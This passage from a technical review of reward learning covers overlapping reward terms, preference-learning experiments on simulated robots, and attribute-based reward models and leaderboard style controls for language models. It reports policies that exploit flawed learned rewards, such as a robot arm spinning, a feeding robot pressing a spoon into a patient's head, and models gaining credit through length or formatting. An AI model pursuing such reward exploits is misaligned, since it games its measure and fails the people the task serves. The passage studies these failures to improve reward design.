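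The method also needs a value for that correlation, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. Their linear version lost some of its advantage in tests where the true reward included terms missing from its list.

### Double counting without distribution shift

Double counting can cause a preference mismatch without changing behaviour. In the two-crash example, the reward function ranks the crashes wrongly even if both are already in the data and nobody trains a policy. The fitted version correlates at about 0.94 with the true reward when repair, harm and wear vary independently, so it counts as a correlated proxy even though it misranks some ordinary pairs.

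This reward can also misdirect a policy that never does anything unusual. Suppose a little effort could prevent either 1 unit of repair cost or 1.5 units of harm to others. People would prefer to prevent the harm, by 1.5 to 1, but the learned reward counts repairs double, so it scores preventing the repairs higher, by 1.33 to 1.

New comparisons in which x₁ and x₂ change separately would show that people care only about x₁, and the fit could then correct the 0.6/0.4 division. Comparing more crashes can't fix the double count, though, because that requires changing the reward terms. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy doesn't help either when the reference policy already produces the misranked crashes.

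## What have experiments with simulated robots found?

In a simulator, researchers can write down the true reward, use it to answer the comparisons, and then score the trained policy on it, whereas with real people they could only ask whether the policy looked right. These experiments confirm that a learned reward can predict comparisons well and still produce a bad policy, but few isolate the effect of overlapping terms.

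Tien and colleagues, who ran the spoon-feeding experiment, call their work the first systematic study of causal confusion in rewards learned from preferences. Causal confusion means a model relies on something that accompanies preferred outcomes but isn't why people prefer them.

### Accurate rewards and failing policies

The three main tasks all involve moving the end of a robot arm to a target. In Reacher, an arm with two links has to bring its fingertip to a point on a plane. A second robot has to feed a patient without spilling the food, and a third has to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

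For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then degraded it by replacing some or all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories, from very good to very bad. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. A neural network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward for one million steps and another on the true reward for as long. The results are averages over three random seeds.

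| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Distribution shift could explain this gap, but the policy training could also have failed even though the learned reward was fine. To check, Tien and colleagues scored both policies on the learned reward. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The policy trained on the learned reward also scored higher in the other two tasks, so the learned reward itself was wrong.

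The check had a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward strongly favoured the policy trained on the true reward, so the poor result came from policy training. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. Tien and colleagues think this simplicity is why the network learned the reward correctly.

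More comparisons helped in only one of the three main tasks. In feeding, the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In itch scratching, the success rate never exceeded 1.3%.

### Redundant inputs and irrelevant ones

The Reacher policy learned to spin the arm because the learned reward rose slightly with the angular velocity of one joint. That velocity was correlated with the true reward in the training data but isn't part of the true reward. The policy could make the arm spin much faster than it did in the training trajectories, so even a slight slope was enough to produce this behavior.

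In the feeding task, the misleading input was the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth along each of three axes. Together, these differences determine the true distance, but the network didn't learn that the reward should start to fall once the spoon passes the mouth.

Tien and colleagues sort the inputs into causal ones, which affect the true reward, and distractors, which don't. Removing the distractors generally improved the policy, but it didn't help in the feeding task, because the signed difference is a causal input. Removing distractors therefore isn't enough if the model can learn the wrong relationship between a causal input and the reward.

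Joint speed in Reacher is a correlated but irrelevant input, so it isn't redundant in the sense Knox and colleagues use. The signed difference is closer to being redundant, since it measures the same outcome as the distance whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth. But the network never had both quantities as separate terms, so this failure didn't come from dividing weight wrongly between them.

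The improvement from removing distractors is also hard to interpret. In Reacher, the distractors include the angles of both joints and the coordinates of the target. Together these determine the fingertip's position relative to the target, which the network also receives directly as a causal input. Removing the distractors therefore removed both duplicate and irrelevant information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

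In itch scratching, adding a redundant input helped. Under the true reward, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to detect a scratch, but it didn't learn to do so. Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance by adding an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. The other inputs completely determined this one, but with it the network no longer had to combine several variables to detect a scratch.

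### A linear reward with extra terms

*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper, contains the experiments whose rewards are closest to a weighted sum of named terms. The researchers fitted linear rewards to 2,000 comparisons, starting with a few terms chosen to match the true reward. For feeding, these were the distance to the mouth and the number of food particles in the mouth and on the floor, counted separately. Policies trained on the fitted rewards succeeded 99.7% of the time in feeding and 90.7% in itch scratching.

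They then added the simulator's raw measurements, such as joint angles and contact forces, a few at a time. Success fell as they added more terms, even though the chosen terms stayed in the reward and a fit that gave every new term a weight of zero would have worked as well as before.

In both tasks, the fitted reward gave a large weight to force. Successful feeding involves light contact with the mouth, while most failed attempts dropped the food without touching anyone. The feeding policy learned to press the spoon against the patient's head, and the itch-scratching policy pressed the tool against the robot's own base.

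The itch-scratching task has strictly redundant terms. One of the chosen terms was the force applied at the itch, and one of the added terms was the total force applied by the tool, which includes the force at the itch. In the training data, successful attempts raised both. Pressing on the base raises only the total, and the robot can do that without finding the itch. The policy exploited this partial overlap, as in the example where adding references to a report is easier than making it more accurate.

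The choice of comparisons may have made this worse. The researchers ranked 120 trajectories and used only pairs at least 60 places apart, expecting large differences to be easier to learn from. But the much better trajectory in a pair probably feeds the patient, touches the mouth and keeps the food off the floor all at once. Such pairs resemble the 390 in the lane-and-kerb example, which determine the total weight of two terms but not how it is divided between them. The fit also penalised the absolute size of the weights, which favours overlapping terms with larger numerical values. The scale used to measure force could therefore have affected its weight, though the experiment didn't test this.

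Changing the source of the trajectories didn't prevent the problem. The researchers tried recordings from partly trained policies and recordings of a person steering the robot, deliberately making good, mediocre and bad attempts. With the person's recordings, fewer trajectories were enough for a good fit, but policies still performed worse when the reward included more raw measurements.

### Noise, hidden inputs and attempted repairs

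The comparisons so far contained no errors, but Tien and colleagues also simulated a person who sometimes chose the worse trajectory, mislabelling just under 3% of pairs. These errors reduced performance, especially when the network also had distractors. Surprisingly, training on more of these noisy comparisons seemed to make the policy worse, even though the error rate barely changed. Random errors should matter less as the data grow in a correctly specified linear fit, but that result doesn't cover a large network whose training stops early.

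Hiding part of the true reward caused a different failure. When the feeding network's inputs didn't include the number of food particles, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but didn't keep the food on it. The learned reward put extra weight on one component of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and on a joint angle and parts of the robot's action that were irrelevant to the true reward. Weight from the missing quantity had shifted to the available ones, as happens in a linear fit with a missing term.

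A larger network can learn a reward that is more accurate on the training trajectories but less accurate on the states that policies reach. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance measure that ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best. On the training trajectories, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that policies reached in training, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

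They also tried two repairs:

- **A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour.** They used a second network to estimate the KL divergence from the original trajectories, and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policy appeared to exploit the penalty too. They didn't update the second network during policy training, so the experiment doesn't rule out methods that do.
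- **New comparisons during training.** In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward still predicted test comparisons accurately, and the policy still performed poorly.

The failure of the second repair shows that comparisons of new behaviour don't always correct a learned reward, although they did for the Pong agent that Christiano and colleagues trained. A flexible reward network may have many faults, and correcting one may only lead the policy to exploit another.

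### Choosing comparisons in grid worlds

The choice of which trajectories to compare can also affect what the reward model learns. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than robot simulations. In three of the six tasks, an agent walks to a goal cell carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents usually walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. A policy trained on a reward for calm water could earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

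The other three tasks change between training and testing. In one, the agent has to pick up a key. In training, most keys are yellow and most distracting objects aren't, but in testing both can be any colour.

A method called IMPEC builds a ranked list of recordings. It repeatedly chooses the recording whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about the reward network's weights, then finds its place by comparing it with a few recordings already on the list. The final list implies an answer for every pair on it, and the network trains on these implied answers too.

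The implied answers add less information than the same number of new answers would. A reward gives each recording a single score, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. The implied answers can change how much influence each recording has on training, but they can't rule out a reward that already ranks neighbouring recordings correctly. Consistent with this, leaving them out raised failed runs only from 2 in 25 to 3 in 25.

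Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with ordinary preference learning on randomly chosen pairs. Both methods received 300 answers in the simpler tasks and 600 in the harder ones. The average returns over five runs per task were as follows.

| Task | Ordinary method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, with water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
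| Lava, with water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal position changes | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Pick up the key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to the right door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better on average than the ordinary method in all six tasks, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one. In the lava task with water, returns had a standard deviation of 12.8 under the ordinary method and 2.0 under IMPEC. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to how often each method learned the wrong goal entirely. In a larger test with 25 runs, the ordinary method failed 6 times and IMPEC twice, a difference that is suggestive but still not significant (p = 0.08). A method that selected informative pairs without building a ranked list also failed 6 times.

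Chen and colleagues also report that the ordinary method needed ten times as much data to give equally consistent results. That figure compares the ordinary method's 1,500 comparisons with IMPEC's initial 150. IMPEC used another 150 answers to rank recordings, so the ratio of human answers is five to one. The ranking answers also have to be reliable, because a single mistake can misplace a recording and create several wrong pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and kept the noise in their experiments fairly low.

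### Adding a reason to each comparison

A person can also say why one option is better. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the larger box is red and the smaller one blue in every comparison, the answers alone can't show whether size or colour matters, but the explanation "I prefer this one because the box is larger" shows that size does.

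In a linear reward, such comparisons don't determine how the weight is divided between size and redness. If only the stated reason may contribute to the choice, the weight on redness must be zero.

Their method, ReCouPLe, applies this idea to a network without named terms. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector q, which we can scale to length 1. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector φ. The reward is φ·t, and it splits into two parts:

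φ·t = (φ·q)(q·t) + remainder.

The method trains the part of the reward along the reason's direction to predict the person's choice. The strict version also pushes the remainder to be equal for the two trajectories. The looser version only encourages the part along the reason's direction to differ between them by more than the remainder does. Both versions include a penalty that keeps the part along the reason's direction from becoming the whole reward.

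The network still has to learn which properties belong along the direction for "larger". If every large cube were red, it could encode redness along that direction and still satisfy all these conditions. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when the robot has to place it in a bin, so size is the only property that fits the reason "larger" in both tasks.

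Hwang and colleagues trained on 1,000 computer-generated comparisons per task, then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward was still higher for the trajectory with the larger cube.

| Method | Pick up, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit, each task separately | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Bradley-Terry fit, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
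| Both tasks, with reasons used for an extra prediction | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Reported reward accuracy is up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. This matches the result for picking up, which was 82.0%, compared with 54.0% for a fit trained on only that task and without reasons. The fit trained on both tasks together is a fairer comparison because it had the same trajectories and answers. It reached 60.0%, so the ratio is about 1.4. With four tasks, the advantage nearly disappears, as the strict version averages 87.8% and the ordinary fit 86.4%. Having more tasks that paired size and colour differently seems to have helped the ordinary fit catch up.

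Reasons made a larger difference when the network saw camera images instead of a list of each cube's size, colour and position. With four tasks and swapped colours, the strict version averaged 98.5% and the ordinary fit 70.5%.

The third method in the table used the same reasons in training but hardly improved on the ordinary fit. When Hwang and colleagues removed ReCouPLe's requirement on the remainder, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87.2% to 72.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from this requirement, which prevents anything other than the stated reason from explaining the choice.

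Giving reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. On the picking-up task, the strict version reached 73.3% with 200 comparisons per task, while the ordinary fit on both tasks reached 69.3% with 2,000. Writing a reason takes more effort than choosing an option, but giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78.3%.

The other headline figure, a twofold improvement in policy performance on new tasks, comes from one new task, in which a robot had to pick up a puck and place it on a goal after the reward model had trained on three related tasks. The baselines were the ordinary fit on all three training tasks and the method that uses reasons for an extra prediction. Hwang and colleagues show the success rates only in a chart. On this task, the strict version ranked 66.3% of comparisons correctly, the looser version 62.7%, and the two baselines about 55%. The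 test had only 100 pairs, so each percentage has a sampling error of about 5 points.

These policies also faced an easier test than those of Tien and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues used the learned reward to score existing recordings and trained policies only on those recordings. Such a policy has less opportunity to find behaviour that the reward scores too highly than one that can try new actions for a million steps.

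### Reasons from real people

The simulated reasons were always relevant. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In the puck tasks, the program calculated how much each part of the true reward contributed to the difference, and usually selected one of the largest contributions as the reason. A real person may mention whatever was easiest to notice, or give a reason that fits two overlapping terms equally well. In the two-crash example, "It did less damage" would fit both the collision penalty and the repair penalty. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

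Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, fitted a linear reward using both comparisons and questions about which feature was important. The robot keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it after each kind of answer. An answer about importance can therefore favour one set over another even when both predict the same choice.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a study with real people and a physical robot, which learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. When a person's demonstrations show no clear pattern in some feature, the person may not care about it or may just not have attended to it. The robot asks about such features in ordinary language, and the person then gives a few more demonstrations. When the robot explained its uncertainty in terms of features, it learned rewards closer to what people wanted than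 when it used other kinds of explanation. However, the method assumes that features vary independently once the robot knows which ones the person is trying to control. Features are often correlated in practice, as the paper acknowledges, so the result may not hold for overlapping terms. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the same problem for linear rewards, using targeted comparisons to clarify the features that earlier teaching left unclear.

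### How strongly the terms overlapped

None of these simulated experiments varies the strength of an overlap while keeping everything else fixed. In the cube tasks, size and colour match perfectly within each training task. In the tasks that change at test time, Chen and colleagues use the misleading arrangement in 90% of training environments. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, the correlations depend on how the expert policy moves. Adding raw measurements to their linear reward increased the overlap, but also the number of weights to fit from the same 2,000 comparisons, which could have lowered success by itself.

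The neural-network results are also hard to apply to a reward that is a weighted sum of terms. A network can fail because it relies on the wrong input or, as in the feeding task, because it learns the wrong function of the right input. An engineer who lists the true distance as a term has ruled out the second failure. A more direct test would use a linear reward with two named terms, set their correlation to values such as 0, 0.5 and 0.95, and measure the true reward of the resulting policies at each value.

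## How do overlapping attributes affect reward models for language models?

When people rate a language model's responses on named attributes such as correctness and clarity, researchers can directly measure how strongly the attributes overlap. The robot experiments did not measure this. In one public dataset, the ratings for two attributes correlate at 0.94.

### Five ratings for each response

That dataset comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It contains 21,362 responses, two for each prompt. At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity measures how advanced the language is, and verbosity measures how long and wordy the response is relative to what the prompt asked for. Wang, Dong and colleagues had already collected ratings of the same five attributes for responses from a weaker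 language model in *HelpSteer* (2023).

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The two columns differ partly because the responses differ. The language models that wrote the HelpSteer2 responses were nearly always coherent, with an average coherence of 3.64 out of 4. The researchers think this is why factual accuracy determined which responses were helpful. These correlations could therefore shift again if a policy starts to write differently.

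The instructions to annotators show that helpfulness and correctness are redundant, which a correlation of 0.94 does not. The instructions describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it includes correctness by definition, as the collision penalty in the two-crash example included repairs. The ratings can still differ. In one example from the instructions, a prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both attributes, while a full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

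Some of the correlation between helpfulness and correctness probably comes from the annotators. Individual annotators agreed on helpfulness at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, the average helpfulness ratings of two separate groups of three people would correlate at about 0.92. Helpfulness and correctness correlate even more strongly, which suggests that an annotator who rated a response too highly on one attribute often did so on the other.

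The weak correlation between complexity and helpfulness doesn't show that the two attributes are redundant. Stronger language models may write more helpful responses and also use more advanced vocabulary, even if the vocabulary doesn't make the responses more helpful.

### Combining the ratings

A reward model trained on these ratings predicts five numbers for each response, which then have to be combined into one score. HelpSteer2 searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the better response in 2,985 pairs, for each of two reward models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

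| Weight | 70B model | 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

(The paper prints the second helpfulness weight as "0, 3", presumably a misprint for 0.3.)

The helpfulness weight is less than half as large for the bigger model, while no other weight changes by more than a fifth. This could be because helpfulness and correctness are nearly redundant. If their differences within pairs also correlate at 0.94, variance inflation roughly triples the standard errors of both weights. But the two reward models may also make different kinds of errors, and we can't tell from two sets of weights which explanation is right.

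To train policies, the researchers used only the first three attributes:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

If a factual error lowers helpfulness and correctness by one point each, the combined score falls by 1.45. If an unwelcome tone lowers only helpfulness by one point, the score falls by 0.65. Annotators gave both responses the same overall quality rating, but the factual error lowers the score more than twice as much. That may be a deliberate choice for a model that people rely on for facts. It may also have a statistical cause, since a reward model predicts helpfulness with some error, which can shift part of the weight on helpfulness to a correlated attribute.

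Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone to test whether the other four were needed. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model 92.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also asked annotators to compare the two responses to each prompt directly. The strength of these preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness.

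Helpfulness ratings missed part of what annotators preferred. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons gave the highest accuracy, 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for comparisons alone. Both methods weighted strong preferences up to three times as heavily as slight ones.

The next dataset in the series uses the same weighted fit. The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) output a single score, so there are no weights to divide between attributes, but engineers also have no separate verbosity score to inspect or subtract.

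### How much credit does length deserve?

The first HelpSteer dataset was meant to stop reward models from preferring unhelpful responses just because they are long. This is hard because length also correlates with things people want. The correctness rating, for example, covers completeness, and a complete answer often takes more words.

If people usually choose the longer response, they may like length itself or want completeness, or something else may both improve the answer and lengthen it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the example of an answer that works through the steps of a reasoning question. When the more complete response is always the longer one, every way of dividing credit between completeness and length fits the comparisons equally well.

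Real data include short complete answers and long empty ones, so a fit could separate length from completeness if it had a good measure of completeness. But completeness is harder to measure than word count. If a linear reward includes length but not completeness, the fit gives length some of the weight that completeness should have, as happens with any missing term.

The same weight on length could then mislead a policy, because adding words is usually much easier than adding facts. But setting the weight to zero could also be a mistake. If completeness has no term of its own, length may be the only part of the reward that favours a full answer over a fragment.

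### Subtracting a verbosity score

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the correlation with verbosity directly. Their reward model, ArmoRM, works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a linear layer predicts 19 scores from it, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
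2. Each score rᵢ is replaced by rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbose, where r_verbose is the verbosity score. The constant λᵢ is set so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
3. A small network reads the prompt and chooses a weight for each adjusted score. It can give safety a large weight on a risky prompt and a small one on a maths problem.
4. The weighted sum is the reward. The small network learns its weights from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.

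The weights in step 3 can't be negative, so the network couldn't penalise verbosity by itself. Most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, and any non-negative weighting of them would have favoured long responses.

With ordinary correlation, the constant has a simple formula:

λᵢ = (correlation of rᵢ with verbosity) × (standard deviation of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of verbosity).

ArmoRM applies the same idea using rank correlation, which has no such formula. The constant depends heavily on the reference data. For human ratings of helpfulness, the formula gives 0.27 on the original HelpSteer data and 0.10 on HelpSteer2. ArmoRM's reference dataset is UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Zero correlation on those responses doesn't guarantee zero correlation on the responses of a policy trained later.

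There is also a deeper objection. Suppose λ is 0.5, and compare two responses.

| | Original score | Verbosity | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The adjustment reverses their order. This is correct if the original score equals true quality plus half the verbosity, because the adjusted scores are then the true qualities. But the original score may already equal true quality, and correlate with verbosity only because better responses tend to be longer. In that case A is better, and the adjustment has created a preference mismatch. Both cases can produce the same correlation, so it isn't enough to tell which one applies.

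A reward that depends only on completeness would fail ArmoRM's test wherever complete answers are longer. A less strict requirement is that the score stay the same when only the length changes. Checking this requires pairs of responses with the same content but different lengths, which ordinary preference datasets rarely include.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its underlying network. Most of the gain came on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and on hard chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8), while accuracy on easier chat questions fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity adjustment, because ArmoRM also added the attribute ratings and the prompt-dependent weights.

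### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a score for each model. In August 2024, LMSYS, which ran the site, added four style covariates to the fit: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

For each vote, the chance that model A wins is a logistic function of

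β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where β is a model's score, z measures a difference in style, and γ is the weight of that difference. Each z starts as a ratio, (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value), which LMSYS then normalised. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (short pieces of text) have a ratio of only −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a ratio of −0.33. The leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone.

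This resembles the home-advantage example. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, it would be hard to separate the effect of length from the model's score using votes. In practice the same model writes answers of many lengths, and this variation helps the fit separate the two.

LMSYS fitted the style weights in three ways.

| Style feature | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
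|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

Lists seem to matter a good deal when length is left out of the fit, but their weight falls by 72% when it is added. We'd expect this if long answers contain more lists and the list term had been capturing the effect of length. The weight on length hardly changes when formatting is added. If one unit is a standard deviation, a length advantage of one unit gives a model a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent.

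That is a modest effect on any single vote, but it can move a model a long way on a crowded leaderboard.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A model's rank also depends on which covariates the correction includes. Claude 3 Opus rises only two places when corrected for length but eight when corrected for formatting, even though length has by far the largest weight. In the formatting-only fit, the formatting weights include some of the effect of length.

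LMSYS acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that length may correlate with substantive quality. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length weight includes some credit for quality. The adjusted ranking then takes that credit away from models that write thorough answers. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may ramble when it doesn't know the answer. LMSYS proposes randomised trials to settle the question.

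*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar correction to an automatic test that uses a language model to judge answers. It fits a model of the judge's preferences, then predicts what they would be if both answers had the same length. The correction raised the test's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, which is good evidence that the automatic judge had favoured length more than human voters did. We can't conclude from this that the correction left real quality untouched, because the Arena votes of that time included whatever credit people gave to length.

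Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the leaderboard's method by adding the number of emojis and a tone label assigned by a language model. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena thinks is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. For those prompts, controlling for tone removes credit for doing what the user asked, which is part of the answer's quality.

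According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two covariates in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. They correct for the advantage of appearing on the left and the advantage of coming from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The position correction is easier to justify than the one for length, because an answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. The company correction is less clear-cut, since a model may really be better at continuing a conversation that a related model started. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. People may well care about loading time, but it isn't a property of the text.

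### Training on comparisons and attributes together

Correcting for length alone may not be enough once a policy starts to optimise the reward. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method, ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length, and a new one, SMORM, which trains one network with two outputs. The first output is a single score fitted to comparisons, and the second is a set of attribute scores fitted to HelpSteer2 ratings. The training loss adds the Bradley-Terry loss for the first to the squared error for the second, so both shape the features the network learns.

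The researchers used a language model with 2 billion parameters for both the reward models and the policies. They took the prompts for policy training from a different dataset than the reward models' training data. In one test, they trained the policy with reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts. In the other, called best-of-n, the policy generated up to 405 responses to a prompt, and they used the reward model to pick one. They evaluated the results with a separate reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences from the same source as the prompts.

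With ODIN, judged quality rose modestly in the best-of-n test but fell during reinforcement learning. Averaging the scores of separately trained single-score and attribute models worked better than ODIN, but in the best-of-n test it did worse than the ordinary single-score model. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, which had far less training data. SMORM beat all the alternatives in both tests. Its single score alone did about as well as the average of that score and the attribute scores, so the benefit seems to come from the shared features. In a separate comparison, joint training also let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline trained on the same attribute data.

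These experiments don't show that SMORM divides credit correctly between overlapping attributes. The judge was also a learned reward model and may have had its own length bias. The researchers used only HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so extra text can't explain the results, but SMORM still had information from the ratings that ODIN lacked.

One version of SMORM scores responses by the unweighted average of the attributes. With all five HelpSteer2 attributes, this would give helpfulness and correctness two fifths of the weight combined and reward verbosity as much as correctness. The weights that the HelpSteer2 researchers found by search penalized verbosity instead.

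Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a response's average attribute score is at least c times its single score, minus a constant ε. If c is positive, a higher single score therefore guarantees a higher minimum average. The guarantee is weaker when ε is larger, and it applies only to the average, so a response with a high single score can still score low on a particular attribute, such as correctness.

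### Separating causal from non-causal factors

ODIN, ArmoRM and style control all require someone to name the unwanted attribute in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, divides the network's internal representation of a response into a causal part, meant to hold what people's preferences depend on, and a non-causal part, meant to hold everything else, such as length or flattery.

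The reward is a linear function of the causal part only. Three further pressures shape the division:

- A penalty on the amount of information in the causal part discourages it from keeping anything that doesn't help to predict preferences.
- A second network tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make this network fail.
- A third network has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that neither can simply discard information.

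Yang and colleagues trained reward models and policies with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They tested each on data like the training data and on other datasets, five for mathematics and four for dialogue. They report that their method produced more accurate reward models and better policies than existing methods, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

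The design gives no obvious reason for sensitivity to length to fall. If longer responses usually win the comparisons the method learns from, length helps predict the winner. The second pressure then pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the third pushes it into the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Only the information penalty counteracts this. It can remove length if completeness already explains people's choices, but length may be simpler to encode than completeness.

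Ignoring length is also easier to justify in mathematics than in dialogue, because padding doesn't make a proof more correct, but a person asking for advice may want the extra detail.

### Measuring what a reward model responds to

The weights inside a network don't have names, so researchers need another way to find out how much it rewards each attribute. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, proposed a measure called the feature imprint. They first label the responses in a preference dataset for intended features, such as helpfulness, and for unintended ones. They then regress the reward model's scores on these labels:

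score = β₀ + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error.

Each coefficient is one feature's imprint, which is how much the score changes with that feature when the other labelled features stay the same. A large imprint for an unintended feature, such as length, would suggest that the reward model rewards something it shouldn't.

Like any other regression, this one can assign part of one attribute's effect to another that overlaps with it. Suppose a reward model responds only to completeness, with a coefficient of 1, and the completeness labels are as noisy as the camera's damage estimates in the earlier example. If completeness and length correlate at 0.8, the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.33, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the reward model favours long answers.

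A reward model is easier to test than a group of annotators, however, because it gives the same text the same score every time and can score any text a researcher writes. The researcher can pad a response without adding content and compare the scores of the two versions. Padding may also make the response less clear, so this test doesn't always change only the length.

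## What happens when a rubric counts the same quality several times?

The weights in a rubric are visible to anyone who reads it, unlike weights hidden inside a network. A rubric can still count one quality several times, because its writer may list the same requirement in different words without noticing.

### From checklist to reward

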